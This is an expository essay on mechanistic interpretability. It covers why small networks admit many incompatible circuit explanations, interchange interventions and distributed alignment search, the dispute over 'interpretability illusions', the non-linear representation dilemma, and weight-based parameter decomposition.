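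The other strategy, "what-then-where", begins with an algorithm and searches the network for it. Suppose the algorithm computes $U$, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and $V$, which is 1 if at least one input is 1. It then outputs 1 if $U$ and $V$ are both 1. On the input (0, 1), both are 1 and so is the output. On (1, 1), $U$ is 0. If we run the algorithm on (0, 1) but replace $U$ with its value from (1, 1), the output becomes 0.

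If some group of neurons represents $U$, then copying their activations from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) should change the network's output in the same way. With four possible inputs, there are 16 such pairs. The alignment is perfect if the network and the algorithm agree on all 16 for every intermediate variable.

| Is there only one | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| circuit? | 85 circuits made no errors |
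| reading of a given circuit? | 536 consistent readings per circuit, on average |
| algorithm that aligns with the network? | both algorithms they tried aligned perfectly |
| location for a given algorithm? | 159 perfect alignments for the two algorithms together |

This makes 45,702 explanations of one network with seven neurons beyond its inputs, and most are incompatible with one another. The method counted readings that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1 as one. It also ignored readings in which several neurons together represent one gate, so it underestimates the number of readings.

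Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with a range of logic gates and random seeds, and varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. As the layers widened, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation, and the circuit-first medians are lower bounds because checking the largest circuits would have taken too long. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

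### Where the extra explanations come from

Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. The paper lists all 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network. In half of them, the first neuron computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and the second computes NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0). In the other half, the roles are swapped.

A single neuron can be read as either gate because its value falls as more inputs are switched on, and describing that value as 0 or 1 requires choosing a cut-off. The cut-offs below come from the paper, and the neuron's values are invented to match them.

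| Inputs | Neuron's value | 1 if above −0.003 (NAND) | 1 if above 0.321 (NOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| one of each | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| both 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron is more naturally described as recording how many inputs are on. This count has three possible values and accounts for both readings. Méloux and colleagues' definition of an explanation would allow it, but they searched only over logic gates with two values. Some of the 45,702 explanations may therefore reflect that restriction rather than real uncertainty about the network.

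Other readings conflict only over combinations of neuron values that never occur. Call the two neurons in the circuit's second hidden layer $P$ and $Q$. In two of the 24 readings, $P$ and $Q$ take the values (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) on the three kinds of input, and the network should output 0, 1 and 0. One reading takes the output to be "not $P$", so the last step ignores $Q$, while the other takes it to be "$Q$ and not $P$". The two rules differ only when $P$ and $Q$ are both 0, which no input produces.

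An intervention can set both neurons to 0, which no ordinary input does. This happens if a researcher runs the network on (0, 1) and copies in the value of $Q$ from the run on (1, 1). One reading then predicts an output of 1 and the other predicts 0, so at least one of them is wrong. The circuit-first criterion does not determine which, because it checks a reading only against activations that occur on ordinary inputs. The algorithm-first strategy does use interventions, and it left far fewer explanations in these experiments, but still more than one.

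The 85 circuits don't have to conflict either. A perfect circuit is a subnetwork that would get every answer right without the rest of the network, and many subnetworks can have this property. Similarly, separate groups of neurons in Yavuz's experiments were each enough to change an answer. Two circuits conflict only if each is supposed to be the part that the intact network relies on. Méloux and colleagues think researchers often assume this without saying so, and they list papers that describe discovering "the circuit" for a task.

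### Do larger models have the same problem?

Nobody can list all the explanations of a language model. To get some evidence about bigger networks, Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and a single output. They searched only the small final part and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the first part could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

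This is weaker evidence than it looks. The final part of the network was made narrow so that it could be searched, and that part is about the same size as the XOR network. The result shows that attaching a larger network to the front doesn't remove the problem, but not how many circuits a network without such a narrow section would have.

In another of their experiments, however, they trained one network to compute several logic gates in parallel, and the number of explanations per gate fell as they went from one gate to four, with no clear change after that. They had expected this, because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. A language model performs many tasks, and its explanations have to fit far more than four inputs, which could reduce the number of explanations. But it also has far more parts in which to find an explanation, which could increase the number. We don't know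 which effect is stronger.

Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why. That seems fair, particularly since there are already signs of the problem in language models. For example, output-trained SAEs learned quite different dictionaries from different random seeds.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) found that dictionaries don't converge on one set of units as they grow. They moved elements from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Some of these elements improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. They then trained another SAE on the dictionary vectors of an existing SAE. It split many of the elements into parts, which suggests that the elements of a large dictionary may not be basic. An element for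 Einstein, for example, became a combination of elements for scientists, Germany and famous people.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of parts, and they don't think feature splitting has to count as a failure. "Einstein" and "famous German scientist" could both be acceptable descriptions, but the two dictionaries may still lead to different predictions about the model. Removing the part for Germany might disrupt all of the model's output about Einstein if later layers respond to him as a unit, but it might change only his nationality if they use the parts separately.

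### Can simplicity break the tie?

Méloux and colleagues doubt that taking the shortest of the thousands of explanations would work. They ask whether one additional node is a good enough reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. In their experiments, simplicity also didn't single out one explanation. For example, the two readings in which NAND and NOR swap places are mirror images with the same number of gates, so neither is simpler.

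Even when one explanation is clearly simpler, it may not describe the actual mechanism. Buller makes this point with a memory experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966. Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and asked whether it had been on the list. People took longer when the list was longer, so they seemed to be going through it item by item. The digit's position on the list made no difference to the time, which suggests that people went through the whole list even after finding the digit, although stopping there would have been more efficient.

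A preference for efficient procedures would have picked the wrong explanation here. Buller concludes that researchers shouldn't choose between theories of cognition by simplicity alone, since the brain isn't guaranteed to be efficient. Training doesn't guarantee efficient neural networks either. For instance, Li and colleagues suspected that some of their bracket models had kept a rule from early in training, even though it no longer affected how they handled familiar strings.

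Simplicity is still a good reason to prefer one description of a mechanism to another when both are accurate. "Add $n$" is a better summary of the computer's rule than "double $n$ and subtract $n$" for anyone who only wants to predict its answers. But the fact that one rule is shorter is weak evidence about which steps the computer takes.

### Agreement at a higher level

Rival explanations often have much in common. The two computer programs both multiply five numbers and then add something equal to $n$. In both mirror-image readings of the XOR network, one neuron detects when both inputs are on and the other detects when both are off. A researcher could report only what the surviving explanations share and leave the rest open.

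This is sensible as long as what remains still describes something inside the network. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels of understanding an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and its physical implementation. All 45,702 explanations agree at the first level that the network computes XOR, but that is the behaviour they were meant to explain. Agreement is informative only if it also covers at least part of the algorithm.

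Explanations at different levels can also both be right without sharing any details. Williams and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. One account may treat a neuron's firing as a single step in some larger process, while another explains the firing itself, which involves the opening and closing of ion channels. Similarly, an account of a language model in terms of attention heads could be true alongside an account of how one head's weights produce its attention pattern.

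This doesn't help with the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level. They count two explanations as incompatible only if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the algorithm in different parts of the network.

Rival explanations might also be just different notations for the same theory. For example, physicists can write classical mechanics in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form, and both make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues cite this as a case where scientists accept more than one account. Buller argues that computational theories are different because the process they describe is itself a series of operations on symbols, so a different series is a different process. This argument clearly applies to the computer that doubles $n$, but less clearly to the XOR network,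 where "NAND" is a label a researcher has given to a range of numbers.

### Prediction and control without uniqueness

The most radical reply is to stop requiring a single correct explanation. On a pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues trace to philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen, an explanation is good if it serves its purpose, and two explanations may serve the same purpose equally well. Researchers who only want to predict and control a model's behaviour can use any explanation that lets them do so.

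*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warned that a successful intervention can mislead researchers about the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had developed one of the methods it criticised, replied in part that they could still use their explanations to predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues think this reply resolved the dispute by making clear what the explanations were for.

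In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team adopted a related position as a research strategy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards practical problems, with progress measured by success on test tasks. This strategy doesn't depend on any theory of explanation. Someone could accept it and still believe that every model has one actual mechanism, but that finding it isn't worth the effort.

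Prediction is a weaker standard than it sounds, because it matters which behaviour is predicted. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn (1998) argues that psychologists want to predict behaviour that depends on what people think. If predicting any behaviour were enough, physics would already have done much of the work, since it predicts how fast people accelerate when they fall off a building.

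Two explanations that predict an intact system equally well can give different predictions once it is damaged, which is a further difficulty for anyone who wants to control the system. Suppose a fault in the computer from Buller's example makes any doubling step return its input unchanged. If the program ends with $+n$, the input 6 still gives 126. If it ends with $+(2n-n)$, the last step now adds 6 and subtracts 6, so the output is 120.

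Researchers who edit a language model are in a similar position. Two explanations may be equally useful on every input and intervention tried so far, yet imply different changes to the weights. A pragmatist can correctly reply that the explanation that fails was never good enough for that purpose, but the researcher needs to know which one will fail before making the change. If the purpose includes untested interventions, a pragmatist has much the same reason as anyone else to want the actual mechanism.

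### Different explanations for different aims

Explanatory pluralism is a milder position, on which explanations describe real mechanisms but no single explanation is best for every purpose. Williams and colleagues support it and think that someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need to divide the model up differently from someone who wants to detect deception.

Even defenders of a much more realist view accept part of this. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it and on the concepts they already have. They quote what they call "Dmitry's Koan", the saying that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision.

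Pluralism explains how two researchers with different aims can give different accounts of one model without either being mistaken. It doesn't resolve conflicts between accounts that share an aim. For example, someone who wants to know whether the last step of the XOR network uses $Q$ still gets two incompatible answers.

### Is there one explanation to find?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless think that interpretability has a definite target, which they call the "ur-explanation". This is an idealised account of a model's behaviour on some set of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned, and they argue that it is unique. They require explanations to refer to real parts of the model, so an idealisation that only helps people make predictions doesn't qualify.

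They use this idea to separate two standards. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if its outputs match the model's. They define its explanatory faithfulness as how closely the intermediate activations it implies match the model's at every layer, for inputs from the chosen distribution. As an explanation of a human speaker, Block's machine could meet the first standard but would fail the second.

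The stricter standard alone doesn't identify one explanation of the XOR network. The 24 readings of one circuit all fit the same activations, so comparing activations on a chosen distribution can't distinguish them. Whether a neuron computes NAND or NOR depends on where the reader puts the cut-off, and the readings that differ about $Q$ do so only on a combination that no input produces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe explanatory faithfulness as requiring the explanation to follow the model's causal structure at each stage. That requirement would exclude at least one of the readings about $Q$, but researchers would have to intervene on the model to find out which.

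So there may be a unique fact about how the network works even if the field's criteria don't pick out a unique description of it. In the XOR network, this fact is the complete set of weights and operations, which anyone can write down. The open question is which short description to give, and any short description has to leave something out. Méloux and colleagues suggest borrowing stricter conditions from the theory of causal abstraction, which they say requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for anything it omits. They don't show that these conditions would leave only one explanation, and they suspect that uniqueness may not be achievable.

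Realism also carries a risk that pragmatism mostly avoids. A model might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts", which matter to its computation but which humans can't understand. The accurate explanation would then be useless to people, whereas a pragmatist could settle for an approximation in familiar terms, provided that it worked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say interpretability depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant, which they conjecture but don't argue for.

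Realists and pragmatists agree most about interventions. If two explanations give the same prediction for every possible change to every part of the network, they are strongly equivalent or nearly so, and a realist has little reason to call them rivals. If they differ on some change, at most one of them can be right about it, and even a pragmatist needs to know which, if either, before making that change. In practice, researchers don't know which case applies to most pairs of explanations, because they have compared them on only a few interventions.

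## When can we say that a network carries out a particular algorithm?

Researchers usually test whether a network carries out an algorithm by changing an intermediate step of the algorithm, making the matching change inside the network, and checking whether the two still give the same answer. If they agree for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This test can distinguish between algorithms that have identical outputs, but the result depends on how freely researchers may match parts of the network to steps of the algorithm.

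### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network outputs the sum of three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It might compute $a+b$ first and then add $c$, or compute $b+c$ first and then add $a$. Both algorithms always give the correct sum, so we can't tell from the outputs which one the network uses.

An interchange intervention can help us tell whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. We run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 7). We then run it on the base input again, but replace one intermediate value with its value from the source run.

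| Value replaced | Its value in the source run | Output for the base input |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| $a+b$ | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

If a researcher thinks that a group of neurons holds $a+b$, she can copy the group's activations from the source run into the base run. An output of 12 supports her hypothesis. An output of 13 suggests that the neurons hold $b+c$, and an output of 6 suggests that copying the activations makes no difference.

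One pair of inputs isn't enough to distinguish the two algorithms, because they sometimes predict the same output. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, both predict 12. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs where the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction. Méloux and colleagues used this kind of test to look for algorithms that aligned with their XOR networks.

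Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition using two maps. The map $\tau$ translates a state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. An algorithm $A$ is an abstraction of a network $N$ if, for every allowed intervention $i$,

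$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run the algorithm.

In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. Suppose a network has to decide, as one step of a longer task, whether two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal. One neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. Both are 0 if the numbers are equal, and exactly one is positive if they aren't. The variable "equal" therefore corresponds to the two neurons having the same value, although neither neuron alone is enough to determine it.

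### Searching for a variable

Trained networks are seldom this simple, and a variable may lie along directions that involve many neurons. Atticus Geiger and others developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to look for such directions.

The researcher first chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions, $k$. For each pair of inputs, a base and a source, she works out what the algorithm would output on the base if the variable had the value it takes on the source. She then runs the network on both inputs, rotates the layer's activations in each run, copies the first $k$ rotated coordinates from the source run into the base run, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. Finally, she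 measures how often the two outputs match on new pairs.

When $k$ is 1, the swap acts along a single direction $v$ of length 1. If $h$ is the base activation and $h'$ the source activation, the network continues from

$$h + \big(v \cdot (h'-h)\big)\,v$$

One of the first tests of DAS used a task from psychology. A network received two pairs of objects and had to say whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Geiger and the other developers couldn't find groups of neurons that corresponded to these checks, but they found the checks by rotating the network's activations.

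### A pathway that the network doesn't normally use

DAS selects a direction because swapping along it gives the desired outputs. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argue that the network may not normally use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units, whose values are $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the input reaches the output only through the third unit. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

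If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit's activation from the source run into the base run changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The difference between the two inputs comes from the disconnected first unit, and the swap transfers it to the dormant second unit. This works for every pair of inputs, so the direction has perfect accuracy even though it leaves out the third unit, which normally carries the signal.

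Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the apple. The model chooses the right name using a signal for whether that name came first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for this signal in the residual stream and another inside a nearby MLP, which previous research had found to contribute little. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of its internal dimensions are disconnected.

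The table shows the effect of copying activations from a sentence with the names in the other order. The second column gives the average reduction in the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they copied | Reduction in the gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
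| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. The residual stream direction was also close (cosine similarity 0.78) to the one that most strongly shifts the attention of the name-copying heads. Makelov and colleagues accept this direction as a success for DAS.

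They found the same pattern when they swapped facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Changing an activation along one direction is closely related to a common way of editing a model's weights. This may explain why, in earlier work, editing a layer could change a fact that the layer didn't seem to store. The edit may activate a dormant pathway instead of altering a stored fact.

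### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called these cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, partly because the test for an illusion also classifies good directions as illusions.

In the three-unit network, even the third unit fails the test. The later layer reads the combination (0, 2, 1), so the part of the third unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the rest is disconnected. Swapping along the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5. If we keep only the connected part, without rescaling it to length 1, the same formula gives an output of 1.8, which is 80% less of an effect. Wu and colleagues conclude that overlap with disconnected dimensions is no reason to suspect a direction. Activations vary in whatever directions the earlier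 layers produce, and these need not match the directions that the later layers read.

Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels in this toy network are artificial, because rotating the hidden units can swap the roles of the false and true directions. They argue that in a real transformer, a rotation like this would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

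Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They regard a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and their own attempt gave 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They point out that the gap between logits can halve without any visible change in behaviour, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In GPT-2 small, though, the right name is initially favoured by about 33 to 1 on average. Cutting the logit gap by 46.7% would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial change for a single direction.

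Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return the source's answer, which is a trivial algorithm, and there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts.

The reply shows that overlap with disconnected dimensions isn't enough to make a direction false, and that users of DAS would have rejected the MLP direction because of its low accuracy. But high accuracy doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, since the false direction in the toy network scores 100%. Copying the whole MLP activation is also a better check than removing the disconnected part. The whole activation includes everything along the trained direction, so copying it should have had an effect if the MLP normally supplied the signal, unless the MLP contained two signals that normally cancel.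 Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely to occur in so many layers.

The dispute may be narrower than the titles suggest, since Geiger is listed as a co-author of both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticised.

### What happens if any map is allowed

DAS uses rotations because researchers assume that networks store variables along directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this assumption. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without restricting the alignment to linear maps, almost any network that solves a task can be aligned with any algorithm for it.

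For example, suppose the adding network's first layer computes $s = a+b$ and passes on only $s$ and $c$. The sources (4, 5, 7) and (5, 4, 7) then give the same activation, (9, 7). The algorithm that computes $b+c$ first predicts 13 and 12 respectively, so no map can make the network match both predictions.

Now suppose $a$ is still present in the activation, although no later layer reads it. The activation is $(s, c, a)$ and the output is still $s+c$. We can describe the same activation by the numbers $(w, c, a)$, where $w = s-a+c$, which equals $b+c$. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the new description is (5, 3, 1). Replacing $w$ with its source value gives (12, 3, 1). Translating back gives $s = w+a-c = 10$, and the network outputs $10+3 = 13$.

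This works for every pair of inputs. A network that adds $a$ and $b$ first therefore also passes the formal test for adding $b$ and $c$ first. The map itself does the missing arithmetic, with a number that the network does not use.

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies to interchange interventions and has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- At every layer, different inputs give different activations, so the network never discards information about its input.
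- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The assumption that different inputs produce different activations fails for the first version of the adding network. Sutter and colleagues prove that it almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if numbers have unlimited precision. When it holds, an activation identifies the input that produced it. A sufficiently complicated map can then compute what the algorithm would do with that input and select an activation that leads to the right output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. Like Block's conversation machine, the map can contain the answers in advance.

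### Aligning algorithms with random networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be found, since a proof that they exist doesn't show this. They trained non-linear maps using small neural networks that can run backwards as well as forwards.

The first experiment used a three-layer network and the task of comparing two pairs. Accuracy with rotations fell substantially at the third layer, which would normally suggest that the results of checking each pair separately were no longer available there, but non-linear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy at every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% in a network with random weights, on a task with two possible answers.

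Every kind of map failed on one algorithm, scoring about 50%. This algorithm copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to maps that were still too simple, because the activations did seem to contain the first object.

Further experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the task of choosing the right name. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned it, though less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, neither of which could do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task, so the maps must have supplied some of the ability themselves.

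The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate both before and throughout training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

### Restricting the map

Rotations seem better here, because they failed when there was nothing to find. But allowing only rotations may miss variables that the network stores in another way. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. Geiger and colleagues know of no such non-linear variable in a pretrained large language model, although some features in these models need more than one dimension.

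Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who used probes had a similar problem, since a complicated probe may learn to compute a concept that the network doesn't use. They tried various ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, including description length, but never settled on one. Sutter and colleagues suggest deciding case by case, and restricting the map to linear functions where there is reason to expect linear storage. They say their results made them lean towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't formally justify this.

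Even when DAS is limited to rotations, a dormant pathway can lead it to the wrong algorithm as well as to the wrong location. No rotation can make the adding network with activation $(s, c, a)$ match the wrong algorithm exactly, but one can if the network also has a dormant direction, always 0, that the later layers multiply by 2 and add to the output. The base and source activations are then (3, 3, 1, 0) and (9, 7, 4, 0). Swapping along the direction (½, ½, −½, ½) gives (4.75, 4.75, −0.75, 1.75), and the output is $4.75 + 4.75 + 2 \times 1.75 = 13$, as the wrong algorithm predicts. The same swap matches the wrong algorithm for every pair of inputs.

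Another safeguard is to require the map to work on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues tested a non-linear map on sentences with new names, its accuracy was low. By contrast, the rotation that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream flipped 74.8% of answers on sentences with new names, objects and wording. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. The wrong alignments of the adding network would still pass a test on new inputs, because they work for all numbers. To reject them, someone has to notice that they rely on a number the network doesn't use or on a pathway it never activates.

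### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem before language models existed. If a physical system implements a program whenever we can match its states to the program's, then almost anything implements every program. A rock, for example, passes through a long series of physical states, and we could label them afterwards as the steps of a chess program. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) made arguments of this kind. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also correspond to parts of the program's state and affect one another in the same way, including in situations that never arise. The rock fails this condition because its parts wouldn't respond correctly if the opponent had made a different move.

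Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's condition precise, and Geiger and colleagues use it to define implementation. A system implements an algorithm if we can redescribe the system's state in new variables without losing information, then group those variables so that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the result. They recognise that, because of the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, this definition again faces the triviality problem unless we limit the permitted redescriptions.

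In one of their examples, a system decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The system computes whether the first pair matches, but its output depends only on a separate computation that gets the answer directly from all four objects. It never computes whether the second pair matches, though we can deduce this from the other two results. The second pair matches exactly when the first pair matches and the answer is "alike", or the first pair doesn't match and the answer is "not alike".

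We can therefore redescribe the system's state as two separate checks, and by the definition the system implements the algorithm that compares them. Intervening on the first check requires rewriting how the system computes its answer, not just changing a stored value.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept even this as implementation. They adopt an interventionist view of explanation, on which explaining something means knowing what would happen if things were different, and the redescription lets us predict that correctly. They add that a true claim of implementation may explain very little. Someone who wanted to understand only a fixed set of inputs and outputs in a single system would need little more than the redescription, but people usually want to know how the system will handle new inputs or further training.

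Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she does this by checking each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect her to do the same with pairs of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues think that an algorithm supports such predictions only if its variables are matched with parts that are native to how the system works. A contrived redescription gives no reason to expect arrows to enter the computation in the right place.

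They think the theorem's maps are hard to find in practice, and say that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn them even with multi-layered networks. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the other alignments were fairly easy to learn, even in random networks.

The minimal definition also makes "this network implements this algorithm" a much weaker statement than most readers would expect. If every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task, the statement adds almost nothing to the fact that the network solves the task. The algorithms then differ only in how simple the map is and how well it generalises. Geiger and colleagues largely agree, saying that implementation alone isn't enough to predict unobserved behaviour. Their disagreement with anyone who says that the network "doesn't really" use the algorithm is mostly about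 the meaning of "implements".

A researcher who always chooses the algorithm with the highest interchange accuracy can also never say that a network has misrepresented something. Suppose a network treats one particular pair of different objects as the same and gives the wrong answer. An algorithm that includes this mistake fits the network perfectly, and the network is carrying out that algorithm correctly. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well.

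### Comparing networks by degree

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other. Otherwise, they measure the degree of equivalence by the distance between the sets of networks that implement each interpretation. This is the greatest distance from any network in either set to the nearest network in the other.

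Nobody can list all of these networks, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They make variants of each of the two networks by altering parts that don't contribute to the task. They check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same network or a variant of the other network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can convert each into the other with little error. If both networks use the same algorithm, each result should occur about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If variants of the same network are always more similar to each other, the score is 0.

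They first tested this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same solution had high scores. Pairs with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting solution with a counting one averaged 0.01. So the score reflected broad similarity between algorithms as well as exact identity.

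Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of choosing the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one that scores as equivalent. However, two of the Pythia models had unexpectedly high scores with particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

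The method still requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter for the task. In this experiment, that knowledge came from the earlier circuit studies. The score also depends on how much the variants differ. If the alterations are too small, each variant will stay closest to the other variants of its own network, even when both networks use the same algorithm.

Sun and Toneva also have to limit the maps between networks and algorithms. Citing Sutter and colleagues, they note that if every map is allowed, the set of networks that implement an algorithm becomes as large as possible, so we learn very little by comparing two such sets. Even with suitable limits, a high score doesn't identify the shared algorithm, so someone still has to interpret one of the networks.

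## Can a decomposition of the model's weights support stronger claims about mechanism?

Causal abstraction tests an algorithm that a researcher has already proposed, and the result depends on how freely she may map it onto the network's activations. In parameter decomposition, researchers split the network's weights into parts and find out which parts the network needs on each input, without having to propose an algorithm first.

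Decomposing the weights is appealing partly because the weights determine the computation, while activations are only its results. A transcoder imitates a layer with a different kind of network, whereas the parts of a weight decomposition belong to the original network, and any combination of them gives a network with the same architecture. Braun and colleagues, who introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, add that training stores whatever a network learns in its weights, so it is natural to look for mechanisms there.

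A parameter component is a vector with one entry for each of a network's weights. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but together they form a single component. Changing the weights along this component should change the output when the network uses the fact, and removing the component should make no difference on all other inputs.

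A toy network shows what such components look like. It compresses five numbers into two and is trained to restore the original five. The compression multiplies the input by a matrix with one column for each number. If only the third number is nonzero, the network multiplies the other four columns by zero. The matrix therefore splits into five components, each with one column of the original and zeros elsewhere, and the network needs only the components for the nonzero numbers.

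### From attributions to random ablations

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues published a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then adds up only the components with the largest estimated effects and trains this sum to reproduce the network's output. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the sum to reproduce some of the intermediate activations, because the components might otherwise learn to produce the same outputs by a different computation.

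The method worked on three toy networks, but each component took up as much memory as the whole network. Researchers also had to decide beforehand how many components should be active, which they wouldn't normally know. And gradients can give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing something, as in the earlier example of a network that outputs the larger of two signals.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which need far less memory. A rank-one piece has the form $uv^\top$ and turns an input $x$ into $(v \cdot x)\,u$, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. The method also replaces the gradient estimates with actual removal. A small trained function predicts each piece's causal importance on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then shrinks the less important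 pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the output.

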